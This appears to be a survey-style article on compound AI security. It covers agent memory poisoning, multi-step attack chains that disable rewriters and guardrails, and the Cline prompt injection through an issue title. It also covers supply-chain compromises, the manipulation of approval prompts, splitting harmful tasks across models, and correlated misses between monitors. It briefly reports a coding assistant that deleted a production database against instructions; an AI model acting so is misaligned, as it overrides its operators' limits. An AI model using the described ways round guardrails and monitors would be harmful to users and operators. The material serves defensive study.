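iXBT's *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти*, a Russian news report, names *IEEE Access* as the journal that published the study. It notes that the researchers constructed the attacks, so the results cannot show how common such attacks are in practice. Neither account gives the share of attacks that single-step checks missed. The study therefore supports testing whole sequences, but doesn't show how much that would improve detection. iXBT also describes a test by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto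 Networks, on an agent built with Amazon's Bedrock service. Injected text changed the agent's summary of a session, and the summary carried hostile instructions into later sessions, much as in step 2 of the help-desk chain.

Some newer detectors examine a memory's effects instead of its wording. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an example in which a content filter flags a suspicious-looking decoy but passes a normal-looking memory that redirects a payment. Removing the decoy changes nothing, while removing the other memory stops the harmful payment. One way to find the harmful memory is to rerun the task without each retrieved memory in turn, but this takes ten reruns if the agent retrieves ten memories.

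Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, looked for a pattern in the agent's actions. If an attacker has stored in memory the address where stolen data should go, the agent must look it up before emailing the data, so a monitor can watch for a memory lookup followed by an email. This works only if lookups are visible as separate actions. It would raise many false alarms with the help-desk assistant, which consults its store before most of its ordinary replies.

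### Adding software and hardware flaws

Promptware covers only attacks on the model, but a compound system also runs on databases, code libraries and shared machines. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that searches for attacks that combine weaknesses across all of them. The user specifies the system, the attacker's goal and the attacker's starting access.

An attacker aims to violate one of five properties: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the components or their connections), safety (the system produces no harmful or incorrect output), availability (the system keeps working) and authorisation (nobody gains access they shouldn't have). A remote attacker can only send queries or add files through the normal interface. A privileged attacker controls some part of the system, such as the document database or a model's training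 data. A hardware attacker can observe or disturb the hardware it runs on.

The framework draws on a collection that includes 100 papers on attacks against models and 100 published software flaws. A language model proposes a sequence of attacks, the framework tests it, and failures guide the next attempt until one succeeds or time runs out. A sequence can also give the attacker more access. For example, a remote attacker who gains control of a component becomes a privileged one, and can then use attacks that were unavailable before. One known flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, let a crafted prompt alter a database, so a remote attacker could plant poisoned documents for other users by submitting a question.

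The main demonstration aimed to get harmful output from a system with several protections. One component rewrote each request, which tends to break carefully worded jailbreaks, and a separate guardrail model blocked unsafe requests. The attack used a software flaw to disable the rewriter, a memory fault to change the guardrail's copy of the request, and a jailbreak against the main model. It exploited two design choices that would each seem reasonable alone. The system kept running when the rewriter failed, and the guardrail and the main model had separate copies of the request, so the guardrail could approve something different from what the main model received.

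Banerjee and colleagues report combined success rates of 57% to 77%, but they calculated these figures instead of measuring the whole attack. In one version, they multiplied a 97.3% chance of causing the memory fault, taken from earlier research, by an 82% chance of evading the guardrail and an 82% chance of the jailbreak working:

$$
0.973\times0.82\times0.82\approx0.654
$$

This assumes that the steps succeed independently. The true rate would be higher if the same requests tend to defeat both models, and lower if different requests do. If each of two steps works on 82% of a set of requests, both could work on anywhere from 64% to 82% of them. The calculation also leaves out the chances of disabling the rewriter and of getting the attacker's program onto the same physical machine as the guardrail. The jailbreaks needed access to a model's parameters, so an attacker facing a closed model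 would have to develop them on a surrogate and depend on them transferring. The demonstration is good evidence that faults outside the model can remove its protections, but the percentages are not reliable estimates of risk.

### Limiting combinations of permissions

Since no filter reliably stops injection, some designers assume it will succeed and limit what the model can do afterwards. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", identified three conditions that together make data theft possible: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the ability to communicate externally. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". The help-desk assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, opens customers' accounts and sends mail.

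Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft but also removes some useful function. An assistant that could not read incoming email could hardly serve as a help desk, and one without account access could answer only general questions. The company could more easily restrict outgoing mail to the address on the customer's account, which would break step 5 of the chain. But external communication is hard to remove completely. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's AI agents that Brodt and colleagues include in their sample, the software sent data only to approved web domains, but one of those domains had expired, and researchers bought it for $5 and could then receive data there.

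The trifecta covers only data theft, so avoiding it doesn't prevent other harm. An assistant that cannot contact the outside world could still delete an account or approve a false refund. In October 2025, Meta published a broader guideline called the Agents Rule of Two. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent.

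Supervision slows the work, and people make mistakes when they approve actions. A help-desk employee who confirms hundreds of correct lookups a day may not notice the one that sends a record to the wrong address. Agents with only two of the properties can also do harm. An agent that sees no private data but reads untrusted messages and sends replies could spread a worm or send phishing links from the company's address.

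More seriously, two agents can each follow the rule but break it together. Suppose the company splits its assistant into two agents. One, the reader, handles incoming email and writes summaries to the document store, so it takes untrusted input and can change things, but has no private data. The other, the clerk, serves logged-in customers, looks up their accounts and sends mail, but the only documents it reads are in the company's own store. Each agent has two of the three properties, yet the five-step chain still works, because the reader writes the false procedure to the store and the clerk follows it a week later.

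To prevent this, the company has to apply the rule to the whole path information takes. Anything the reader writes must count as untrusted, even after another model has summarised it. If the clerk receives the reader's summaries, it has all three properties, so the company has to either supervise the clerk or keep the summaries away from it. Starting a new session doesn't help if the new session can read what the old one stored.

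### Separating untrusted data from control

Other designs let an agent read untrusted text but stop that text from determining which actions it takes. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent makes its whole plan from the user's request before it reads anything else. If a customer asks where her order is, the plan might be to find the order, read the delivery company's latest email and send her the delivery date. An instruction in that email cannot add a new step, such as forwarding her account record.

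The injected instruction can still change the data that the planned steps use, for example by giving a false delivery date. Fixed plans also make the agent less able to respond to what it finds. Brodt and colleagues describe how an attacker can get around a fixed plan by delaying the attack. The injected text leaves a conditional instruction in the conversation, which takes effect when the user later says something ordinary, such as "thanks". The agent then takes the harmful action in response to that new message, after the original plan has finished.

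A stricter design uses two models. The first controls the tools and sees only trusted requests. The second reads untrusted text but has no tools, and ordinary software carries its answers to wherever the first model's plan needs them, without showing them to the first model. Even if the second model obeys an injected instruction, it can only return a wrong answer. Brodt and colleagues rate the loss of usability as high, since the models cannot freely share a conversation. Developers also have to redesign the application and write rules for each new tool.

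Both designs need a trusted request to start from, which the help desk often lacks. When a customer emails to ask for a change of address, the email contains both the task and the untrusted text. The company could have the reading model choose from a short list of permitted tasks and require a login before any of them begins, but the assistant could then no longer act on requests outside the list.

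Separating the two models within one session doesn't stop chains that pass through storage unless the software also records where each piece of stored text came from. If the second model's wrong answer is stored as an ordinary company document, the controlling model may later treat it as trusted. Separation also doesn't help if the attacker has already changed the controlling model. If planted tickets have given that model a backdoor, the attacker can put the trigger in a customer's request, which the design treats as trusted. The software that keeps the two models apart also has to be secure, because a flaw in it could let untrusted text reach the tools without involving either model.

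## Attacks that pass through people, suppliers and several models

A company that runs an AI model usually gets much of the surrounding software from others. The help-desk company might write its own rules for looking up accounts, but use outside packages to send requests to the model, connect to the mail server and build each new version. Its threat model lists the places where a customer can reach the assistant, but an attacker who alters one of the outside packages can reach the account database without using any of them. An attacker can also get an employee to approve a harmful change, or use harmless answers from the assistant to finish a harmful task with another model.

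### From an issue title to a software release

Cline is an AI coding assistant whose developers publish a command-line version on npm, a public site for JavaScript packages. On 17 February 2026, an outsider published an unauthorised version there. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, traces the weakness to an AI model that sorted new GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on the project's page.

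| Step | What the attacker relied on | Test that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| An issue contains a hidden instruction, and the sorting model runs commands | The model had a command line and read text from strangers | Indirect prompt injection against the sorting model |
| The commands alter stored files that the release job reuses | The release job trusted files that a less protected job could change | A review of what each job can write and what the release job reads |
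| The release job loads the files and exposes the token for publishing on npm | The job had access to a long-lived token | A search for long-lived tokens in the release process |
| The developers try to cancel the token but delete a different one | The developers trusted a management page that showed no active tokens | An attempt to use the old token |
| The attacker publishes a new version | npm accepted anyone with a valid token | A check by users for a signed record of where the package came from |

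Rizwan says the flaw made the first three steps possible. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an outside investigation, found that the attacker actually got in through an issue whose title contained an injected instruction.

An isolated injection test would have caught the first step, but the testers might have rated it as minor. The sorting job ran in a temporary environment and could read the code but write only to issues. It became dangerous because it shared stored files with the release job, and a test of the model alone would not cover that sharing.

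The developers also had time to break the attack chain. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January and got no answer until he disclosed it publicly on 9 February. The team then removed the sorting job within 30 minutes but left the exposed npm token active. An injection test on 10 February would have found no flaw, but anyone with the token could still publish to npm.

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Its only change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, so it did little harm. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) rated the impact as low despite many downloads. The attacker could have used the same access to distribute malware.

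### Altered packages

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that forwards an application's requests to the AI provider the developer chooses, so it often holds keys for several providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole keys and passwords from the machines that installed them.

According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised on 19 March. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated process for building and publishing releases. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), two of LiteLLM's executives, name three mistakes that exposed the publishing credentials. The process did not pin Trivy to one known version, all its steps ran in a shared environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials. A routine check for unpinned software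 would have caught the first mistake, but to catch the other two, testers would have had to ask what a hostile scanner could read.

The attackers then uploaded their versions to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malicious code was never in the project's public source code. Comparing the packages with that source would therefore have revealed it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attack did not affect users of its official container image, a ready-made copy of the software with components fixed at specific versions.

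Estimates of the scale vary. LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which summarises a report by the security organisation OWASP, cites nearly 47,000 downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of victims because automated systems may fetch the same package many times. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a stolen 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

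The sources also disagree about who did it. The OWASP summary attributes the attack to an autonomous bot that needed no human direction after launch, but Snyk and Datadog Security Labs name a hacking group, TeamPCP. The attack is therefore weak evidence that an AI can carry out such a chain alone.

A supplier can also earn trust before abusing it. The OWASP summary describes postmark-mcp, a package for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions, then added one line of code that sent data out. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* summarizes a Cisco report on what appears to be the same package, a fake email connector that copied outgoing messages to an attacker. Neither summary gives the number of victims.

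The attack relied on users trusting an update because they had trusted the previous version. A review at installation would have passed any of the first fifteen versions. Reviewing the changes in each update could have caught the sixteenth, and so could sending a test email through the connector and recording every address that received it. Testing the model for prompt injection would have missed the attack, because the connector could copy messages even when the model had written them correctly.

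An attack on a supplier can also give the attacker the write access to training data that poisoning requires. The March malware looked for database passwords. If it had stolen the password to the help-desk company's ticket database, the attacker could have written both the questions and the answers in the next month's training examples. This longer chain remains hypothetical, since the published accounts describe stolen credentials but no poisoned models.

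### People as steps in a chain

LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, got past a rule that required two people to agree to a release. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that after March, the company had begun signing its releases and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish them. In the week of the attack, the team relaxed this rule so that engineers could send out fixes daily. Any two engineers could then publish a release, one starting it and the other approving it.

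The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) relays the company's analysis of how an attacker exploited this. In May, someone on the team accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The team flagged the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, the attacker used it to steal a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then used the owner's access to steal two engineers' tokens. On 21 October, the attacker started a malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The release received about 49,000 downloads in under two hours.

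The later analysis shows that the controls were not independent, although LiteLLM (2026) wrote on the day of the attack that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The owner's token gave the attacker a way to the engineers' tokens, and those satisfied the approval rule. A test in which one engineer tried to publish alone would have shown that the rule worked. To find the weakness, testers would have needed to start with the owner's stolen token and see how many other accounts they could reach.

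The release process took its source code from a repository called "Berri-AI" instead of the real one, "BerriAI". A program that compared the names exactly would catch the extra hyphen, which a person reading the build record could easily miss. The signature did not reveal the wrong source, because LiteLLM's own process had built and signed the release.

Code review had little chance of stopping any of these releases. In the Cline attack and both LiteLLM attacks, the attackers added their changes when building or publishing the package, so the official source code that reviewers would read stayed clean.

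Approval prompts can also fail because the model may write the description that the employee reads. Suppose a hostile email controls the help-desk assistant. The assistant asks an employee to approve sending a customer her record, but the address belongs to the attacker. If the prompt shows only the assistant's explanation, the employee can't tell that the address is wrong. The software should therefore display the recipient's address from the outgoing email itself.

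If approval prompts appear too often, users may approve whole categories of action in advance. The OWASP summary describes a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool, that let attackers exploit a user's list of pre-approved commands. An attacker could alter the agent's environment so that a normally harmless command on the list did something harmful. Cursor would then run the command without asking, so the user had no chance to notice anything odd.

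Support staff can undo a limit that holds against every attack on the model. The account software returns a record only after its owner has logged in. This protects the record only if nobody else can log in as the owner, but many companies let support staff reset logins for customers who have lost access. An attacker could get the assistant to pass a case to an employee with a note that it had verified the customer's identity. If the employee trusts the note and changes the account's email address, the attacker can reset the password and log in, and the software will release the record as designed. To prevent this, the company would have to make staff check identities without relying on anything the assistant wrote.

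These incidents are anecdotes about human review. They show that it can fail but not how often, since companies rarely announce the bad releases and false requests that an employee stopped. The rate matters because an attacker may get several tries. If an employee catches 90% of hostile requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

$$
1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65
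$$

If the company investigates as soon as the employee rejects a request, the attacker may get only one or two attempts. The 65% figure applies when the employee rejects each request and nobody follows it up. Employees may also catch fewer hostile requests in routine work than in a short test, so a company should measure the detection rate during routine work.

### Models that are safe separately but not together

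*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker who uses several models without breaking into or deceiving any of them. At each turn, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt, and can use the answer in the next prompt. The attacker wins if any answer meets a harmful goal within a fixed number of turns.

A capable model may refuse a harmful task, while a weaker one may attempt it but fail. Both can pass a misuse test, since neither produces the harmful result. But many harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that is harmless alone and an easy part that is harmful. An attacker can complete such a task by giving the difficult part to the capable model and the easy part to the weaker one.

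Jones and colleagues divided tasks in two ways. In the first, a person chose the division in advance. In the second, the weak model proposed three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the capable model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. For comparison, the researchers gave each model the whole task. They also had each model do all the parts itself, to show whether the attacker gains from using two models or only from dividing the task.

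In one experiment, the task in each of 300 test cases was to write a program with a deliberate security flaw. The next table shows the results with Claude 3 Opus as the capable model, which never succeeded alone. The interaction effect is calculated on the assumption that the attacker could not write such a program without a model.

| Weak model | Weak model alone, better method | With Claude 3 Opus | Interaction effect |
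|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

The best-known result, a rise from about 3% to 43%, comes from the pair of models that gained the most. Mixtral gained much less because it could often do the whole task alone. Two of the Llama models also gained little, probably because they were too weak to finish the task even with a good program to start from. Combining models therefore helps most when the weak model is just capable enough to do the easy part.

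The same pattern appeared in other tasks. For hacking scripts, the best combination succeeded 22% of the time, while no model alone exceeded 11%. For explicit images, the combined rates on three sets of prompts were 14%, 30% and 54%, compared with at most 12% for any single model.

GPT-4 judged the programs and scripts, and a model had written most of the tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to real attacks. Jones and colleagues labelled the images without knowing which method had produced each one. They did not try hard to jailbreak the capable models, so a skilled attacker might have done as well with one model. The models they tested are now old, and they expected the risk to grow as both weak and strong models improved. The success rate of combinations may well rise, but the Mixtral result suggests that their advantage over a single model could shrink once freely available models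 can do the whole task.

An AI provider would find this kind of misuse hard to detect, because the capable model receives only harmless questions. The attacker can run an open-weight model privately for the harmful part, so no provider need see it. A provider can sometimes link many accounts to one customer, as Anthropic did with the distillation campaigns, but here that would only gather the harmless questions in one place. The attacker also needs far fewer questions than someone copying a model. In the second method, the capable model answers three questions for each harmful task.

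The usual response to a jailbreak is to train the model to refuse, but a model that declined every programming question that might help an attacker would also be much less useful to everyone else. Jones and colleagues recommend testing each new model alongside other models an attacker could use, and retesting as new models appear. A provider could measure how much its model adds to what an attacker can already do with open models, as the table shows for Claude 3 Opus.

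### Whether these are failures of AI robustness

Security engineers could reasonably object that most of these incidents had little to do with AI. Cory Michal, AppOmni's security chief, told ITPro that the March LiteLLM attack was a software supply-chain compromise and "not just an abuse of model behavior". Check Point researchers made a similar point about two other flaws in LiteLLM, one of which let any user take over the gateway. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, both were familiar types of error and had established fixes.

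LiteLLM is software that passes requests to models, and the malware in the March attack could have stolen the same passwords from a machine that never used a model. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), nonetheless classes the attack as an AI incident because it involved "an AI system (LiteLLM)".

A clearer test is whether the attack would still have worked against a model that never follows a hostile instruction. The March attack and the postmark-mcp attack would have, so neither required a failure of model robustness. The Cline chain would have stopped at the first step, because the attacker ran commands only by getting the model to obey an issue title.

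Even so, the model's failure was only one of the causes. Rizwan writes that giving the model a command line while it read strangers' text was equivalent to giving one to every GitHub user. Cline's developers responded by removing the sorting job, separating stored files from the release process and replacing long-lived tokens, none of which made a model better at resisting injection. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the attack as a combination of well-understood weaknesses. A more resistant model or tighter limits on the job's access could have stopped the attack, but limiting access was more reliable because an attacker could keep opening issues until one worked.

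The answer can also change during an investigation. LiteLLM first suspected that October's stolen tokens came from logs, where they had sometimes ended up because Anthropic's Claude Code included them in its messages. That would have made an AI tool's behaviour a necessary step in the theft. Two days later, the company traced the theft to the leaked master key instead.

A company that divides its testing by type of failure can therefore miss a chain like Cline's. Its AI team might record that a model with few permissions had followed a stranger's instructions, and its security team might record that two internal jobs shared files. Neither team would have reason to treat its finding as urgent. A 2025 case in OWASP's report gives the teams another reason to work together. A coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. No attacker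 was involved, but one who took control of the assistant through an injection could have done the same.

The misuse that Jones and colleagues studied is harder to call a security failure, because nobody stole a password, exploited a software flaw or gained unauthorized access, so a security team has nothing to patch. It is also not a robustness failure in the usual sense, because the capable model did what its developer intended. An assessment would catch the harm only if its threat model included the attacker's other models.

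## How defences interfere with one another and fail together

To guard against all these attacks, the help-desk company might train its model to resist hostile wording, limit how much the model learns from any one ticket, plant a watermark so that it can recognise stolen copies, and filter incoming email. Even if each defence works on its own, it can make a different attack easier, and two defences against the same attack can both let the same message through.

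### Why a defence can make another attack easier

Adversarial training makes evasion harder, but experiments have found that it also makes membership inference easier. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed dozens of such side effects in *SoK* and conjectured that most come from overfitting and memorisation.

A model overfits if it does much better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record. For a record *z* with input *x* and label *y* in a training set *S*, let *f*ₛ be a model trained on all of *S* and *f*ₛ₋𝓏 a model trained on everything except *z*. Then

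$$
\text{mem}(z)=\Pr[f_{S}(x)=y]-\Pr[f_{S-z}(x)=y]
$$

Suppose models classify a certain ticket correctly 95% of the time if they were trained on it and 15% of the time if they weren't. The ticket's memorisation score is the difference, 0.80, so the models mostly get it right because they were trained on it.

During adversarial training, the model has to fit each training example and altered versions of it. The training examples therefore have more influence on the model's answers, and its answers on them differ more from its answers on records it has never seen. Membership inference detects that difference. A larger training set reduces the effect, while a larger model increases it.

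Adversarial training may also make a model easier to extract. Duddu and colleagues found a report of this but no explanation. They suggest that a robust model gives the same answer to many similar inputs, so an attacker copying the model learns about a wider range of inputs from each answer and needs fewer queries. No experiment in their survey tests this explanation.

Other defences have similar side effects. A developer can protect against poisoning by removing unusual records and retraining, but the new model memorises other records, exposing their owners more to membership inference. Differential privacy protects against membership inference by limiting memorisation, but it also leaves training records closer to the boundary between two labels, so a smaller perturbation can push them across it. One study found that well-chosen settings avoid this.

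The conjecture explains known side effects better than it predicts new ones. Duddu and colleagues list factors that link each defence to each attack, such as model size, and record whether each factor should raise or lower the risk. For adversarial training and membership inference, four of the six shared factors suggest a lower risk and two a higher one, but the experiments found a higher risk. To predict this, an expert has to know that the difference between training records and other records matters more than the other factors. Still, the team used the method to predict two side effects that nobody had studied, and its experiments supported both.

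### Three conflicts in six pairs

Some defences directly undo each other. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 image classifiers to test this. They took three methods that help an owner show that someone has copied a model or its training data:

- With a watermark, the owner plants a backdoor to identify copies, here by training the model to give chosen labels to 100 odd images.
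- With radioactive data, the owner makes tiny changes to some training images. A model trained on them does measurably better on the changed images than on the originals.
- With dataset inference, the owner leaves the model alone and tests whether a suspect model treats the owner's training records differently from other records.

They combined each method with adversarial training and with differentially private training. The table gives the results on three image collections.

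| Ownership check | With differentially private training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Conflict: the model recognises 12–36% of the marked images, down from 97–99% | Conflict: the watermark survives, but robust accuracy falls by 7 to 18 points |
| Radioactive data | Weaker signal, but still usable | Conflict: the signal almost disappears |
| Dataset inference | No conflict | No conflict |

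A watermark works only if the model memorises a few strange examples, which differential privacy prevents. Radioactive data survives differentially private training because many altered images push the model in the same direction, so no single image needs to have much effect. Adversarial training destroys the radioactive signal by replacing every training image, including the altered ones, with an adversarial version.

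Combining the watermark with adversarial training left the watermark working but reduced the model's resistance to evasion. A company that added a watermark to a robust model would have to repeat its evasion tests to discover the damage, because testing only the watermark would show nothing wrong.

The count of three conflicts depends partly on the thresholds Szyller and Asokan chose. They counted a loss of more than 10 percentage points of robust accuracy as a conflict, but allowed a watermark to lose up to 30. On one dataset, private training weakened the radioactive signal by about two-thirds, but they did not count this as a conflict because the owner could still detect the signal.

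They also tried to resolve the conflicts. Weakening one defence to preserve the other did not help enough to be worthwhile. Training on the watermark images separately, without the privacy limits, restored recognition of them to 97% and 99% on the two simpler datasets and to 67% on CIFAR-10. It is unclear whether the resulting model is still differentially private, though the watermark images need not contain anyone's private data. Separate training did not resolve the conflict in either pairing with adversarial training.

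Dataset inference avoided every conflict, but it can falsely flag a model as stolen when its developer trained it independently on similar data.

### Predicting conflicts without testing every pair

Eleven defences make 55 pairs, and each pair may need several training runs to test. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents Def\Con, a method that predicts conflicts from a few questions about how each defence works. Def\Con assumes the developer applies the defences in a known order.

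1. Do both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If so, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or all the training data, because it overwrites the earlier one's work. Otherwise they are compatible.
2. If they act at different stages, does the earlier defence rely on a weakness in the model, as a watermark relies on a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
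3. If it does, they conflict when the later defence removes that weakness.

Suppose the help-desk company watermarks its model and later worries that planted tickets have given it a backdoor. It could prune the model, deleting the parameters that seem to carry the backdoor. Def\Con predicts a conflict, because the watermark is itself a backdoor and pruning can remove it along with the attacker's. When Duddu and colleagues tried this combination on a classifier of face photographs, recognition of the watermark fell from 100% to zero.

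They scored Def\Con by balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs. On eight pairs that earlier researchers had tested, it got seven right and scored 90%. They had used earlier work to design the rules, so this is a weak test. On 30 pairs that nobody had tested, Def\Con got 27 right and scored 81%. Adjusting the defences' settings removed one of the conflicts it had missed, which raised the score to 86%. A simpler rule, which accepts any two defences that act at different stages, scored 40% on the eight pairs and 36% on the 30.

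Of the 30 new pairs, eight conflicted. Def\Con identified five of these and missed three, and it raised no false alarms. Missed conflicts are the more dangerous kind of error. A developer can therefore use Def\Con to rule out bad combinations, but the ones it approves still need testing.

One of the conflicts that Def\Con missed is between adversarial training, which protects against evasion, and pruning, which protects against poisoning. A single attacker might use both attacks together. Def\Con predicted that the two defences would be compatible, but in tests, pruning reduced robust accuracy from 77% to 46% on pictures of clothes and from 37% to zero on faces. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the parameters that store a backdoor overlap with those that make the model robust. A company that pruned its model after finding a backdoor could lose its protection against evasion without noticing.

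Def\Con can also predict a conflict correctly but for the wrong reason. It predicts that adversarial training will conflict with a watermark by weakening it, but Szyller and Asokan found that the watermark survived and robustness suffered. A developer who trusted the explanation would check the watermark rather than the model's robustness.

Def\Con compares only the defences a developer already has. A developer using it would not learn that adversarial training makes membership inference easier, unless they also had a defence against membership inference. Duddu and colleagues tested it only on small image classifiers, and they left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, all of which Def\Con predicts will conflict.

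### Side effects in language models

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for side effects in 32 language models, each modified to reduce a particular risk. They made 18 of the models by applying six defences to three base models, and other researchers had released the remaining 14. Each defence targeted safety (harmful answers), fairness (social bias) or privacy (revealing personal information).

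Their method, CrossRiskEval, compares each modified model with its original on three measures for each of the two kinds of risk that the defence did not target, giving 192 comparisons. They excluded 26 in which the original risk and the change were both very small, since a tiny change can look large as a percentage of a tiny number. Of the 166 that remained, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. The risk rose in 83 cases and fell in 45.

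Chance alone would produce only about eight significant results in 166 comparisons, so many of these side effects must be real differences between the models. Some are small, since a 4% rise in leaked email addresses counts as one significant increase, just as a 60% rise does. Meng and colleagues tested each model five times, varying only the random choices it made while answering. They did not retrain the models, so some differences may come from one training run rather than from the defence.

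To test whether any further training would have the same effect, they took four cases where a risk had risen and gave the original model a similar amount of training on mathematics problems. The risk fell in two cases and rose by less than half as much in the other two. Ordinary training therefore does not fully explain those four increases, though the cases were selected because the risk had risen.

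The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. In the team's own 18 models, safety defences lowered other risks more often than they raised them, while fairness defences did the opposite. DPO, a training method that teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, moved a small Llama model 28% further from human judgements about privacy but brought a larger one 9% closer. A company can't safely assume that a defence will have the same side effects on its own model as on someone else's.

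### How weak tests hide side effects

Some side effects appeared only under harder tests. One of the privacy tests measures how often the model refuses direct requests for sensitive information. Another is an attempt to extract real email addresses from the training data by giving the model the start of a sentence that would naturally end with one. In one Mistral model, a defence called Safe Unlearning did not change the direct test score but raised the success of extraction by 60%. In a small Llama model, the same defence improved the direct test score by 31% but worsened the extraction result by 13%.

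The two tests measure different things, because a model can learn to refuse a question without losing the information that would answer it. Someone who avoids the kind of question the model has learned to refuse may still extract the information.

These percentages are relative changes. If extraction had succeeded on 5% of attempts before the defence, a 60% rise would bring the success rate to 8%. The company would still want to know about the rise, because the direct test would have shown no change.

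Meng and colleagues also looked for the cause in seven cases. They found neurons whose activity pushed the target risk and the other risk in opposite directions. They then froze the parameters attached to those neurons and repeated the defence training. In five cases where a defence had raised another risk, freezing these parameters cancelled 35% to 196% of the rise, and the defence still met its original target. A figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than in the undefended model. They selected these cases, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

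None of these tests measures combined attacks. They cover safety, fairness and privacy one at a time, and one of the nine measures counts refusals of harmless questions, which would be of little use to an attacker. Meng and colleagues also left out filters outside the model. Their results show that a defence can change the model that every later attack will face, but not whether two attacks on that model would reinforce each other.

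The help-desk company already has to repeat its jailbreak tests after each monthly fine-tuning, and it also needs to repeat its other tests after adding a defence. For example, if it trains the assistant to refuse hostile requests more often, its old figure for how easily the assistant leaks tickets no longer applies to the current model.

### Defences that cover each other's gaps

Defences can also strengthen each other. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker with the weights can remove any outside filter and fine-tune the model, so the protection has to be inside the model.

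Their main defence was to stop the model from learning dangerous information. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models' knowledge with questions about related biology that are harmless in themselves.

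The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject and showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. They suppress knowledge the model still has, so a little more training brings it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning.

Even if filtering the pretraining data keeps a model from learning a fact, the model can still use that fact if an attacker puts it in the prompt or lets the model find it with a search tool. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining, helps because it trains the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, whether the material comes from memory or from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues describe the two defences as complementary.

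But none of the tested defences withstood a staged attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the information in the prompt. This is probably because fine-tuning weakens the circuit breaking and the prompt then provides what the filter removed. Each defence makes up for the other's weakness only while both are working. Testing fine-tuning alone would favour filtering, and testing prompts alone would favour circuit breaking, but neither test would reveal that an attacker could get past both defences by using the two attacks in sequence.

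### When two layers miss the same attack

Suppose the help-desk company checks each incoming email with a filter, then uses a second model to check what the assistant proposes to do, so that an attack has to get past both. The second check adds less protection if the two tend to miss the same attacks.

The joint miss rate is the share of attacks that every layer of defence fails to stop. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares that each of two layers misses, and let φ be the correlation between their misses. Then

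$$
m_{12}=m_1m_2+\varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}
$$

If φ is 0, the misses are independent and the joint miss rate is the product of the two rates. If both layers have the same miss rate and φ is 1, they miss the same attacks, so the second layer stops no additional attacks.

Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. With independent misses, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If φ is 0.4, it is

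$$
0.01+0.4\times0.09=0.046
$$

Out of 1,000 hostile emails, the first layer misses 100. An independent second layer would stop 90 of those, but this one stops only 54, so 4.6% of attacks get through instead of 1%. Testing the second layer by itself would not reveal the problem, because it still stops 90% of attacks in that test.

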